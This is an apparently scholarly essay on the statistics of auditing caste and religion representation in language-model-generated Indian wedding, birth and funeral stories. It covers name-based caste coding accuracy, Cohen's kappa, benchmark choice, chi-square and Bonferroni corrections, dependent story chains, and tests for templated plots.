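Using a language model to code the 7,200 stories would save a lot of work, but much of the evidence on whether models can identify caste comes from research on real people's names. In 2022, *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* reported 73 percent accuracy for a small neural network trained to infer caste from a person's name and state.

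Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, asked current models to sort people into the four administrative groups without any such training. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 75.3 percent of names in land records from Bihar, a state where many surnames indicate caste. It was right for only 57.7 percent of elected village heads in Rajasthan, one of the audit's four states, and other models did much worse. The table shows the percentage of each group in Rajasthan that each model classified correctly.

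| Group | Gemini 3.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5-Turbo | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 56 | 33 | 3 | 5 |
| ST | 67 | 77 | 51 | 97 |
| OBC | 61 | 24 | 19 | 4 |
| General | 47 | 21 | 87 | 3 |
| All | 58 | 39 | 40 | 27 |

Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), reports a sample of 75 people per group. Each group's figure therefore has a margin of error of up to 11 points, but the differences between models are far too large to be due to chance.

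Such errors could make a representative set of stories look biased in an audit. If 100 stories matched Rajasthan's population, 18 would be about Scheduled Castes. GLM-5-Turbo, coding them from names alone with the same accuracy as in this test, would recognize fewer than one of the 18. The researcher might then conclude that the storytelling model had left out Scheduled Castes, when the coding model had failed to identify them.

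Names are better evidence of religion. Gemini estimated that 80.2 percent of a sample of Indian voters were Hindu and 13.9 percent were Muslim, compared with 79.8 and 14.2 percent in the census. Gemini might therefore help with uncertain stories like the one about Ravi, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals. The choice of model matters too, since Qwen3.5-Plus put 16.7 percent of the voters in an "other" category that makes up less than 1 percent of the population.

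Another option is to combine several models. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) describes a majority vote among five models to pick out the part of an Indian name most likely to indicate caste. A vote helps if the models make different mistakes, but not if they are all biased toward the same group. Newer models are also not necessarily more accurate. On a similar task with American voters, Dasanaike found that GPT-6 Luna was less accurate than the much older GPT-4o in all four states tested.

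The audit's caste prompts ask for the caste, so a coder rarely has to guess it from a surname. A model could copy each caste name and the sentence that contains it, and an ordinary program could look up the name in the official lists. People would check the names that aren't on any list. A model shouldn't be used alone to determine whether a caste exists, because a model that can invent a caste, such as the Dashkumar, might also label it as real.

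### Checking whether coders agree

Seth and colleagues report that the coders never disagreed about religious markers, which they describe as generally unambiguous. They don't report how many people coded each story, whether the coders worked independently, or how often the coders agreed about caste.

Two people should independently code the same random sample, perhaps 200 stories, without knowing which prompt produced each one, because expecting more diversity from the history prompts could bias their coding. Percent agreement alone is a poor measure of reliability when one group dominates. Suppose each coder labels 10 of the 200 stories non-Hindu and the rest Hindu, but only five stories are labeled non-Hindu by both. They agree on 95 percent of all the stories but on only half of those each labeled non-Hindu.

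Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. In the example, *p*ₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. With four equally common caste groups, *p*ₑ would be 0.25, and the same 95 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.93.

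A common target for kappa, which measures agreement between coders beyond chance, is at least 0.8. If the coders fall short, they should discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and try again with new stories. Researchers should report kappa separately for religion and caste, with "uncertain" and "invented" among the possible labels. A random sample will contain few stories about small groups, so a second person should also check every story that the first coder labeled as minority, uncertain or invented. If a model does the coding, researchers should test it against human coders in the same way and report its accuracy for each group.

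## Comparing the stories with a population

Coding reduces each set of stories to a few percentages. Variety among the identities is different from a close match to a benchmark distribution, such as a state's population, though the two are easy to confuse. A set of stories can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Variety and match

Suppose a model has written 100 stories set in an imaginary state.

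| Group | Population (%) | Stories (%) | Difference | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 25 | 70 | +45 | 81.0 |
| OBC | 45 | 15 | −30 | 20.0 |
| SC | 20 | 10 | −10 | 5.0 |
| ST | 10 | 5 | −5 | 2.5 |

The simplest measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is (45 + 30 + 10 + 5) / 2 = 45 points, so 45 of the 100 stories would have to be about a different group for the shares to match.

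The chi-square statistic, which Seth and colleagues used, tests whether chance could explain the mismatch:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

*O* is the number of stories about a group, and *E* is the number expected from the benchmark. The four contributions add up to a chi-square of 108.5. The test has three degrees of freedom, because the first three shares determine the fourth. If the model drew each story independently from the population, chi-square would exceed 7.8 only 5 percent of the time and 16.3 only 0.1 percent, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

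Chi-square also grows with the number of stories. A thousand stories with the same shares would give a chi-square of 1,085, but the distance would still be 45 points. A large chi-square is therefore strong evidence of some mismatch, and the distance is the better guide to its size. But the distance is almost never zero. Even if a model matched this population perfectly, its distance would average about 6.5 points in samples of 100 stories.

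Neither number measures variety. For that, a researcher can use the effective number of groups, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*. The result is 1 if every story is about the same group and 4 if four groups have equal shares. It is 2.5 for the stories in the example and 3.5 for the population, so these stories are less varied than the population and match it poorly.

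A second model's stories might be 45 percent General, 25 OBC, 20 SC and 10 ST, which is the state's population with the General and OBC shares swapped. The effective number is again 3.5, because the formula doesn't depend on which group has which share. The stories are exactly as varied as the population, but they overrepresent General castes. They are 20 points away from the population, and chi-square is 24.9.

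Similarly, the audit's baseline birth stories from Tamil Nadu had an effective number of 2.2, the same as the state's population, but the distance between the stories and the population was 47 points. In Odisha, the baseline death stories were slightly more varied than the population (3.8 against 3.6). The explicit prompt, which asked for a different story, reduced the effective number to 2.4 and increased the distance from 30 points to 48. A researcher who measured only the drop in the General share would have missed both changes.

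### Which benchmark to use

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of statistic. The table compares the stories from the first example with five invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | General | OBC | SC | ST | Distance from the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State population | 25 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Families with a new baby | 20 | 45 | 23 | 12 | 50 |
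| Published fiction | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| The model's users | 50 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

When a prompt names a state, the obvious comparison is with that state's population. Population figures are independent of the model and the research team, and most readers understand them immediately. They also set a modest standard, since they don't require more stories about a small group than its size would suggest. But a model could match the population well and still leave out very small groups. Scheduled Tribes, for example, are 1 percent of Tamil Nadu's population, so a set of 100 stories could match the state well without including any tribal stories.

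A population can also contain the injustice that a researcher worries about. Marriages between the General, OBC and SC groups make up 2 percent of marriages in Rajasthan and 14 percent in Odisha, according to the statistics that Seth and colleagues used. In GPT-4 Turbo's baseline wedding stories, the rates were 16 and 45 percent, if the chart's labels are percentages. By the population standard, the model over-represents these marriages, but matching Rajasthan's rate would reproduce the effects of a taboo. Seth and colleagues also write that under-representing such marriages could be a bias, because it would suggest that they are outside the norm.

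The same marriages show how the wrong benchmark can hide a pattern. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model may choose the castes of the bride and groom independently. If it did, the expected rate of mixed marriages would be Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*. They used population shares, while acknowledging that the model probably draws on something closer to its training data, and got 63 percent for Rajasthan, far above the baseline rate of 16 percent. Using the shares in the baseline stories instead gives 19 percent. For Uttar Pradesh, the same change lowers the prediction from 59 percent to 25, and the observed rate was 18.

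Using equal shares as the target requires no census and protects small groups. It suits a collection that introduces children to the communities of a state, where one story about each makes more sense than nine about the largest. But the result depends on how the categories are drawn. If a researcher split the General group into Brahmins and everyone else, its combined target would rise from 25 percent to 40 percent without any change in the population. Anyone who treats a higher effective number as better is implicitly using this benchmark too, because the effective number is highest when all shares are equal.

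The first two benchmarks in the table give the same distance but differ in how underrepresented each group is. OBC families are 30 points below their share of the population and 10 points below an equal share, while ST families are 5 points below their share of the population and 20 points below an equal share.

Another possibility is to count only the people who hold the ritual, which is the most literal reading of the prompt. For birth stories, this means counting families with a new baby, and groups with more children have a larger share of births than of the population. For weddings and funerals, it would mean counting marriages and deaths. Such figures are harder to find by state and caste. The benchmark can also become circular if the prompt names a particular ceremony. Nearly everyone who holds an Annaprasana is Hindu, so an all-Hindu set of stories would look unbiased when compared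 with those families, even though the choice of ceremony may have been the bias.

Published fiction is a fairer standard for testing whether a model exaggerates the skew in what people write, but a poor one for deciding what the model should write. Gillespie says the number of queer couples in a shelf of young adult romances depends on authors, publishers, booksellers, readers' purchases and political pressure. Early television left out some minorities almost completely, so a model that matched it would have left them out too. The comparison is also hard to make, because someone would have to code a representative sample of Indian fiction, in several languages, by the same rules as the model's stories.

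The model's users read most of its stories, and a company might reasonably want them to find families like their own. But internet access is unequal in India, so matching the stories to users would give the least visibility to groups that already have the least access. It would also ignore readers who would benefit from stories about other people. Companies rarely know their users' castes anyway, and asking would create a privacy problem.

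Gillespie thinks there is no right amount of representation for a benchmark to establish. He asks, for example, how often a love story should be about a queer couple, and whether the answer should come from American or global statistics. He thinks any threshold a designer picks will be a political choice that leaves some people dissatisfied, but he is more troubled that a few teams at a few companies make that choice for everyone.

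This is a good argument against treating a census as the definition of fairness, but measurement is still useful. Gillespie writes that developers can and should make these systems less disproportionate, which requires knowing the direction of the error but not an exact target. Some imbalances are also clear without a precise benchmark. Only 7 of the 376 jobs named in his generated love stories were not white-collar, which is unbalanced by any reasonable standard. For an audit of Indian states, population is a sensible main benchmark because it is public and easy to criticize. Researchers should also report results against at least one other benchmark, and be more cautious about any finding that changes with the benchmark.

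### Where the audit's OBC figures come from

Seth and colleagues cite the 2011 census as the source of their caste shares, but it can supply shares only for Scheduled Castes (SC) and Scheduled Tribes (ST). The census form asked whether a person belonged to either group, as Bhardwaj (2026) explains in *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*, and did not ask people outside these groups for their caste. According to Chandramouli, official estimates of the Other Backward Classes (OBC) population are still based on the 1931 census.

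The audit's reference list also includes the Socio-Economic and Caste Census (SECC), a 2011 survey. The government never released its caste data, so it can't be the published source of an OBC total. According to Telangana Today (2026), the government explained to the Supreme Court that the survey had produced more than 4.6 million caste names, which nobody had sorted into backward-class categories. Chandramouli mentions far fewer entries, several hundred thousand. The 1931 census had found 4,147 castes, according to The Hindu. In Maharashtra alone, the 2011 survey recorded 428,777, and 99 percent of these had fewer than 100 members.

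The survey did publish some group totals. In the SECC tables, Scheduled Castes (SC) make up 18.0 percent of households in Odisha and 18.5 percent in Rajasthan, close to the 17 and 18 percent in the audit's benchmark. The benchmark's SC shares are therefore well supported, and the doubt is mostly about the OBC shares.

The origin of the audit's OBC figures therefore remains unclear, but they can be compared with sample surveys. In an official 2019 survey of rural households, reported by Deccan Herald, OBC families made up 67.7 percent of households in Tamil Nadu and 56.3 percent in Uttar Pradesh. The audit uses 70 and 50 percent for the whole populations of these states. The survey covers only rural households, but the comparison suggests that the audit's figures are roughly right.

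Approximate figures are enough for some results but not for others. The General share is the remainder, so an error of six points in the OBC share causes an equal error in the General share. For Uttar Pradesh, the chart has a General share of 20 percent. The corrected share is 29 percent, but it would fall to about 23 with the rural OBC figure.

The choice of benchmark matters a lot for the wedding stories from the history prompts. General castes account for 39 percent of these stories with the implicit prompt and 42 percent with the explicit one. Raising the benchmark from 20 to 29 percent reduces their excess from 19 to 10 points with the implicit prompt and from 22 to 13 points with the explicit one. The choice hardly matters for the state's baseline birth stories, where General castes account for 76 percent.

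### India's new census

India's census is now collecting full caste data for the first time since 1931. Question 10 of the new form asks for "SC/ST/Caste," so everyone can report a caste. Prokerala's *Census 2027* (2026) reports that enumerators began visiting homes in Uttar Pradesh, Goa, Punjab and most of Uttarakhand on December 1, 2026, and will continue until January 4. They will visit most of the country, including the audit's other three states, from January 25 to February 28, 2027. The snow-bound areas of the Himalayas were scheduled for September, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026).

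Better OBC figures may still take a long time. Sharma explains that people who are neither SC nor ST state their caste in their own words and the enumerator records it. These answers give a caste but not OBC status, so someone must match them to official lists before there is an OBC total. Bhardwaj reports that Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party had expected a list of castes for each state, as in the surveys in Bihar and Telangana, and wrote on X that its absence raised "serious doubts on intent." Baudh (2026) goes further, arguing in *Census 2027 will count caste* that the OBC and General groups will remain unseen in the data.

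Researchers who don't want to wait could set stories in Telangana or Bihar, where state governments have already counted castes. The Telangana survey covers 242 castes, and Goli (2026) finds a steep hierarchy of deprivation among them. Researchers could use the survey to compare stories with the population by individual caste, which the four administrative groups don't allow. But a new audit of Telangana would have no earlier stories to compare with.

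### When the stories are not independent

The chi-square test assumes that each story is a separate draw, which is not true of stories in a chain.

Suppose that neighboring stories in a chain have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they are about General castes, and that the correlation halves with each further step. A chain of *n* stories then carries about as much information about the average share as a smaller number of independent ones:

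*n*eff = *n*(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 100 stories give as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the margin of error for a group in half of the stories grows from 10 percentage points to 17. If the model tends to switch groups from one story to the next, ρ is negative and the chain gives more information than the same number of independent stories. With ρ = −0.5, 100 stories give as much information as 300 independent ones.

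A rough correction is to divide chi-square by *n* / *n*eff, which is 3 when ρ is 0.5. In the first invented example, this reduces chi-square from 108.5 to about 36, still far above the 5 percent threshold. For the second model, which had swapped shares, chi-square falls from 24.9 to 8.3, barely above the threshold. Dependence can therefore make a very convincing result marginal, but the largest results remain significant.

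The formula describes correlation within a chain that keeps returning to the same average. It doesn't cover a model whose first few stories fix the makeup of the rest, as in Pólya's urn, because one chain per cell (one combination of state, ritual and prompt) is not enough to measure how much chains vary. If the audit used one chain for each set of stories, the 70 percent share of Scheduled Tribes in Odisha's death stories could be typical of GPT-4 Turbo or specific to that chain.

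The implicit and explicit prompts in the audit differ by only a word or two, so comparing their results can partly substitute for repeating the chains. Across the twelve pairs of caste results, the General share differs by an average of 6 points, compared with about 4.4 from sampling error alone. The squared differences are about 2.2 times as large as expected for independent stories, and most of the excess comes from the birth stories. Some of the excess may be a real effect of the wording. This suggests that chains of GPT-4 Turbo stories varied more than independent samples but didn't produce completely different shares. The evidence is weaker than true repeats would provide, particularly if both prompts started from the same list of baseline stories.

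### Groups with very small expected counts

Chi-square also becomes unreliable when the benchmark predicts only a few stories about a group. A common rule of thumb is that every expected count should be at least 5. In the audit, expected counts fall below 5 for Scheduled Tribes in two states and for several religious groups.

The death stories from Uttar Pradesh show the effect. With the implicit prompt, 23 percent were General, 58 percent OBC, 14 percent SC and 5 percent ST. With the corrected General benchmark of 29 percent, chi-square is 20.3. Most of this apparently strong evidence of a mismatch comes from Scheduled Tribes, which had five stories instead of the expected one and account for 16 of the 20.3 points. Merging SC and ST reduces chi-square to 2.7, which is well within the range of chance.

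Chi-square can also give a probability that is too high. Rajasthan is 88 percent Hindu, and all 100 of its baseline stories for each ritual are Hindu. Chi-square gives a probability of about 2 in 1,000 for such a set, but the exact probability is 0.88 to the hundredth power, or about 3 in a million. Researchers can avoid both errors by having a computer draw 100 stories from the benchmark many thousands of times and counting how often the mismatch is at least as large as the one they observed.

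### Testing 72 sets of stories

When there is no real difference to find, a statistical test with a threshold of 5 percent still gives a false alarm about one time in 20. The Bonferroni correction compensates for running many tests by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Seth and colleagues write that they didn't need it because they compared each set of 100 stories with the census only once and didn't compare the sets with one another. In their view, this eliminated the risk of extra false alarms.

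That reasoning is mistaken. Using fresh stories for each test keeps one test's errors from affecting another, but each test still has its own chance of a false alarm, and those chances add up. Suppose that the model matched the population perfectly in every cell. With 72 independent tests at the 5 percent level, a researcher should expect 3.6 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁷² = 0.975

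The audit's charts also mark significance for each group separately. That makes 144 tests for caste and 108 for religion, plus 12 for marriages between caste groups. Some of these tests are not independent, since a surplus in one group requires a shortage in another, but there are still more than 72 opportunities for error.

The correction is needed because Seth and colleagues draw conclusions about the model as a whole and single out the states where the prompts overcorrected. Without it, a reader who scans all the results for striking ones could mistake chance results for real ones. A researcher who cares only about weddings in Rajasthan could reasonably skip it, because they have only one test and the other 71 sets are irrelevant.

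For 72 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 72, or about 0.0007. A chi-square with three degrees of freedom must then exceed 17 instead of 7.8.

### Which results survive

The audit's published shares are detailed enough to recalculate the results. The table applies the stricter threshold of 17, divides chi-square by 3 for the history prompts, and uses 29 percent for General castes in Uttar Pradesh.

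| Result | Evidence | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| General castes exceed their population share in all 12 baseline sets | The smallest chi-square is 55 | Yes |
| Hindus exceed their population share in the baseline stories from three states | Exact probability of at most 3 in a million for each set | Yes |
| The history prompts reduce the General share | It fell in all 12 rows for both prompts | Yes |
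| General castes still exceed their share in Uttar Pradesh birth stories with the history prompts | Corrected chi-square of 32 and 21 | Yes |
| General castes still exceed their share in Tamil Nadu wedding stories with the history prompts | Corrected chi-square of 44 and 50 | Yes |
| The implicit prompt overshoots in Rajasthan birth stories | Chi-square of 7.2 before any correction | No |
| General castes still exceed their share in Uttar Pradesh wedding stories with the history prompts | Chi-square of about 9 before correction | No |
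| The explicit prompt leaves a higher General share than the implicit one | True in 9 of the 11 rows that differ | No |

The baseline results are the most secure because they come from independent requests and show large gaps that no plausible revision of the OBC figures would close. For the birth stories from Uttar Pradesh to match the population, General castes would have to make up about two-thirds of the state.

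The evidence that the General share drops after the history prompts is nearly as strong, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about what happens inside a chain. If a prompt had no effect, the share would be about as likely to rise as to fall in each row, and the chance of it falling in all twelve would be about 1 in 4,096.

For religion, it helps to treat each chain as one observation. The history prompts produced 18 sets of religion stories in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. If each set was one chain, all 18 chains stayed at least 91 percent Hindu. Assuming the chains are comparable, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 15 percent of such chains would fall below that level. That is good evidence of persistence, though much weaker evidence than 1,800 independent stories would provide.

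The jump in tribal stories about death in Odisha is too large to be explained by sampling error within a chain, even after the correction. But its exact size means little without more chains, and the same is true of the close match between Rajasthan's birth stories and the population with the explicit prompt. Those stories are only about 2.5 points from the population, closer than a perfectly representative model would usually come with 100 stories.

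### A better analysis plan

The audit's three rituals, four states and two versions of the prompt (with and without the caste phrase) make 24 combinations. A repeat could use 100 independent requests for each combination, plus ten chains of ten stories for each history prompt. That comes to 300 stories per combination and 7,200 in total, the same amount of coding as before. The analysis could then go as follows:

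1. Before collecting any stories, choose the main benchmark, the groups and a handful of main comparisons. Two obvious ones are the General share and the Hindu share in the baseline stories, and another two are the changes in those shares with a history prompt. Everything else is exploratory, and the paper should label it that way.
2. For every cell, report the number of stories about each group, the total variation distance and the effective number of groups. Repeat the distance with a second benchmark, and with the highest and lowest plausible OBC shares.
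3. Test the baseline stories against the benchmark by simulation, which works for small groups too.
4. For the history prompts, calculate each group's share within each chain and then average across chains. Leave out the first story of a chain if it started with an empty list, because the model wrote it without any history.
5. Calculate the margin of error from the differences between chains, not from the number of stories. For the distance and the effective number, draw whole chains at random with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this several thousand times.
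6. To compare the implicit and explicit prompts, shuffle the prompt labels among whole chains and count how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one.
7. Correct the main comparisons for multiple testing with Holm's method. It compares the smallest of *m* probabilities with 0.05 / *m*, the next with 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer results.

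The fifth step makes the biggest difference. Suppose that ten chains of ten stories have an average General share of 70 percent, as in the first invented example, and that the chains' shares have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25 / √10, or 7.9 points, and the 95 percent margin is about 18 points. If the stories were independent, the standard deviation would be 14.5 points and the margin about 9. The 100 stories therefore give about as much information as 34 independent ones, a figure the researcher calculated from the variation between chains rather than assumed.

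A margin of 18 points is narrow enough to establish that 70 percent is above a population share of 25 percent, but too wide to distinguish two prompts that differ by 10 points. That would take more chains, and adding stories to the existing ones may help very little. With 20 chains, the margin would fall to about 12 points.

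## Judging whether the stories differ in more than their labels

A language model could write four wedding stories in which the couple's parents quarrel, a grandmother reconciles them, and the whole village dances. The family could be Rajput in the first story, Brahmin in the second, weavers in the third and tribal in the fourth, with new names and different sweets each time. The four stories would score very well on a measure of variety that counts groups, even though they all have the same plot.

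Similarly, Seth and colleagues call most of GPT-4 Turbo's narratives templated and write that the model appeared to be swapping identity labels instead of telling culturally informed stories. Their evidence comes from close reading, two analyses of vocabulary, and the rate of marriages between caste groups, but they didn't measure plots.

### Central words and distinctive words

Core-periphery analysis finds the most interconnected words in a set of stories. Seth and colleagues left out common words such as "the" and linked any two remaining words that appeared within a window of ten words. They then gave each word a core number, which is the largest *k* for which the word belongs to a group whose members all have at least *k* links within the group.

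Suppose that "family," "priest," "fire" and "blessings" are all linked to one another. "Marigold" is linked to "family," "fire" and "camel," and "camel" has no other links. The program first removes words with only one link, which eliminates "camel" and leaves "marigold" with two. It then removes words with two links, which eliminates "marigold." The other four words still have three links each, so their core number is 3, compared with 2 for "marigold" and 1 for "camel." "Marigold" and "priest" both started with three links, but "marigold" has a lower core number because one of its links was to a word with no other links.

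The researchers sorted the core words into four clusters automatically, using k-means. The lead author then read the word lists and proposed themes, which the whole team discussed and revised. Birth stories had the same themes in all four states and with all three prompts: community celebration ("folk," "songs," "dance"), happiness ("joyous," "harmony") and religion ("mantras," "deities," "priest"). Death stories were about a community's grief, with words such as "sorrow," "farewell" and "acceptance."

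These themes are only weak evidence of a template, because human authors would probably also write about joy at a birth and grief at a funeral. The audit has no human stories for comparison.

Log-odds analysis looks for words that distinguish one set of stories from another. Simply comparing how often each word appears works badly for rare words, because a word with three uses in one set and none in the other looks infinitely distinctive. The audit's method therefore adds a prior, which is the word's count in all the stories combined, to its count in each set:

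δ = ln[(*f*₁ + α) / (*n*₁ + α₀ − *f*₁ − α)] − ln[(*f*₂ + α) / (*n*₂ + α₀ − *f*₂ − α)]

*f*₁ and *f*₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sets' total numbers of words. Across all the stories, the word's count is α and the total number of words is α₀. Dividing δ by its standard error, √(1/(*f*₁ + α) + 1/(*f*₂ + α)), gives a *z*-score for ranking the words.

The table shows three invented words in two sets of 10,000 words each, with the two sets together as the background.

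| Word | Baseline stories | Later stories | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regal | 60 | 20 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| gramophone | 3 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| bride | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

"Gramophone" has the larger δ, but its *z*-score is much lower than that of "regal" because three uses provide so little evidence. The audit also applied the method to two- and three-word phrases, which is how "the eldest son" stood out in the death stories.

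Neither method captures the order of events. A story in which the parents refuse and later bless the couple has much the same vocabulary as one in which they bless the couple and later refuse. Log-odds analysis also ranks words for any two sets of stories, even nearly identical ones, so the kind of words at the top matters more than their presence. If the most distinctive words for Brahmin and Dhobi weddings were all names, foods and ceremonies, the two sets might well share a plot.

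### Who marries whom

The marriage test asks whether a groom's caste in the stories has anything to do with the bride's. With *p*ᵢ as the share of group *i*, the rate of mixed marriages expected from independent choices is 1 minus the chance that both partners come from the same group:

1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

For groups of 25, 50 and 25 percent, the chance of a same-group couple is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.375, so 62.5 percent of the marriages would be mixed. With three groups, the expected rate is highest, at 66.7 percent, when all the shares are equal.

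Seth and colleagues applied this to the General, OBC and SC groups. They left out Scheduled Tribes, which are technically outside the caste system and for which they had no marriage statistics. The shares in the model's stories are a better basis than the population shares they used, since stories mostly about General castes contain few potential partners from other groups.

The table shows mixed marriages as a percentage of all marriages. The figures in parentheses are the rates expected from the group shares in the same set of wedding stories.

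| State | Real rate | Expected from population | Baseline | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2 | 63 | 16 (19) | 53 (50) | 59 (56) |
| Odisha | 14 | 57 | 45 (53) | 59 (52) | 54 (54) |
| Tamil Nadu | 3 | 44 | 39 (51) | 58 (52) | 48 (45) |
| Uttar Pradesh | 9 | 59 | 18 (25) | 68 (58) | 65 (62) |

These figures are based on reading the labels in the audit's chart as percentages of stories. The chart's caption could also mean that the labels are increases over the real rate, in which case mixed marriages would be even more common in the stories.

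The real rates are somewhat uncertain too. For these, the audit cites a study that used a national survey from 2005–06. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, reported the study's rates for Hindu marriages as 2.4 percent in Rajasthan and 2.6 percent in Tamil Nadu, which match the audit's figures, but 3.6 percent in Uttar Pradesh, where the audit has 9. The same study put the national rate at 10 percent, while figures in *Whose Education Matters?*, an analysis of inter-caste marriages in India, imply about 5 percent for its sample. These differences are all far too small to explain rates of 50 or 60 percent in the stories.

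Seth and colleagues write that their results largely support independent selection. Calculations using population shares support this for the history prompts but not for the baseline prompt. Using the stories' own shares instead reduces the baseline's average error from 26 points to about 7.5, so independent selection fits the results better than their calculation suggests.

The change in the stories' caste shares also explains most of the rise in mixed-caste marriages after the history prompts. In Rajasthan, the implicit prompt reduced the General share of wedding stories from 78 percent to 23 percent, which alone would raise the expected rate of mixed marriages from 19 percent to 50 percent.

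In real marriages in Rajasthan, a groom's caste group almost determines the bride's, but in the baseline stories the rate of mixed marriages is close to what random pairing would give. General castes dominate GPT-4 Turbo's stories, but the stories largely do not reflect the rule that people marry within their group, as one would expect if the model generated the two castes separately.

A near-random rate could also result from a mix of two kinds of plot. Suppose half of the stories are about a forbidden marriage between groups and half are about an ordinary marriage within one. The rate would be 50 percent, close to what independent selection predicts, even though caste would be central to half of the plots. Many of the later wedding stories were about couples who overcome their families' objections. All eight rates for the history prompts are at or above the prediction, while all four baseline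 rates are below it. Most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that the model sometimes wrote a mixed couple because the plot required one.

Reading the stories about mixed-caste marriages would help tell the two explanations apart. If a Brahmin woman marries a Dalit man and nobody in the story remarks on it, the castes are probably just labels.

Researchers should also record the bride's and groom's groups separately. If every groom were General and half of the brides were OBC, half of the marriages would be mixed, but random pairing based on the combined shares of 75 percent General and 25 percent OBC would give only 37.5 percent. The excess would come from a stock plot about high-caste men and lower-caste women, not from a tendency to pair unlike people. Researchers can test for such a tendency by shuffling the brides among the grooms thousands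 of times and comparing the mixed rate in the shuffled couples with the rate in the stories.

Models can treat caste very differently in other tasks. *Sima AIunty* (2026) had five model families, including GPT, rate possible matches between people with real matrimonial profiles while varying their caste and income. Same-caste matches received ratings up to 25 percent higher than mixed ones, and the ratings of mixed matches followed the traditional hierarchy. Some of this may be an accurate description of Indian society, since social acceptance was one of the things the models rated. But it suggests that models have learned the rule of marrying within caste, even though the couples in their stories are nearly random.

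### Removing the names, foods and places

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) developed a more direct test for templates. They distinguish templated localization, which puts culture-specific names and objects into a fixed plot, from holistic localization, where the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values.

In the templated example, Mark buys a sandwich after baseball practice in Chicago and returns the extra change, while Biren does the same with a samosa after cricket practice in Bangalore. In the holistic version, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai and turns back at the end of a long night to return a passenger's bag.

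The researchers asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for children of 193 nationalities. With five stories for each combination, this came to about 600,000 stories. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama. The test had four steps:

1. Train a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. For GPT-4o mini's stories it scored 0.968, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.005.
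2. Rank all the words by how strongly they are associated with each nationality.
3. Mask the highest-ranked words, a larger percentage each time, until the classifier does no better than guessing.
4. Compare the remaining text across nationalities.

Masking 11 percent of the vocabulary was enough for GPT-4o mini, and the figure ranged from 9 to 17 percent across models. Masking random words lowered the classifier's score much more slowly.

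Masking also made the stories more alike. "Arjun loved playing cricket" and "Timmy loved playing baseball" become the same sentence once a blank replaces the name and the sport. The phrase "there lived a young boy named [blank]" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "[blank] became a role model" appeared in stories for 192.

Bhatt and colleagues measured the similarity of two stories by dividing the number of four-word sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. For stories on the same topic but about different nationalities, masking raised GPT-4o mini's average similarity from 0.0161 to 0.0206, or 28 percent. Masking the same number of random words gave a lower similarity, so the increase wasn't only due to the added blanks.

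Still, a similarity of 0.02 means that two stories share only about 2 percent of their four-word sequences. Shared sequences are good evidence of stock phrases but indirect evidence of a shared plot, because two writers can tell the same story without using the same four words in a row.

The claim that masking makes the stories indistinguishable is also too strong. Bhatt and colleagues trained their classifier on complete stories and then tested it on masked ones, so the drop in its score shows that it had relied on the masked words. A classifier trained on masked stories might find other clues. Some clues remain, because masked stories for the same nationality were still more similar to each other (0.0247) than to those for other nationalities (0.0206). Masking can hide real differences in plot as well. If only the Indian stories were about rickshaw drivers, masking "rickshaw" would remove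 part of what made them different.

For the Indian ritual stories, researchers could mask the castes, names and ceremonies and train a new classifier to guess the caste group from the remaining text. This should be feasible for General and OBC weddings. It wouldn't work for Scheduled Castes in Tamil Nadu, because the stories include too few of their weddings.

### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers looked at plots by reading the stories. Their 11,800 stories for 236 countries mostly follow one outline. The main character lives in or returns to a small town or village that is losing its traditions or faces a threat such as a drought or a developer. The character organizes a festival or another community event, and the town recovers.

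In the Norwegian stories, the warning often comes from a forest spirit. In one of the Ghanaian stories, the heroine teaches everyone traditional dances because the young people are absorbed in their phones. Titles also repeat. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train," and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines."

The best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins a princess and half a kingdom without thinking of returning to his village. A reader who checked only for fjords and Norwegian names would miss this difference. Some Indian stories differ from the usual outline because the main character wants to leave the village for an education, but many of these characters eventually return.

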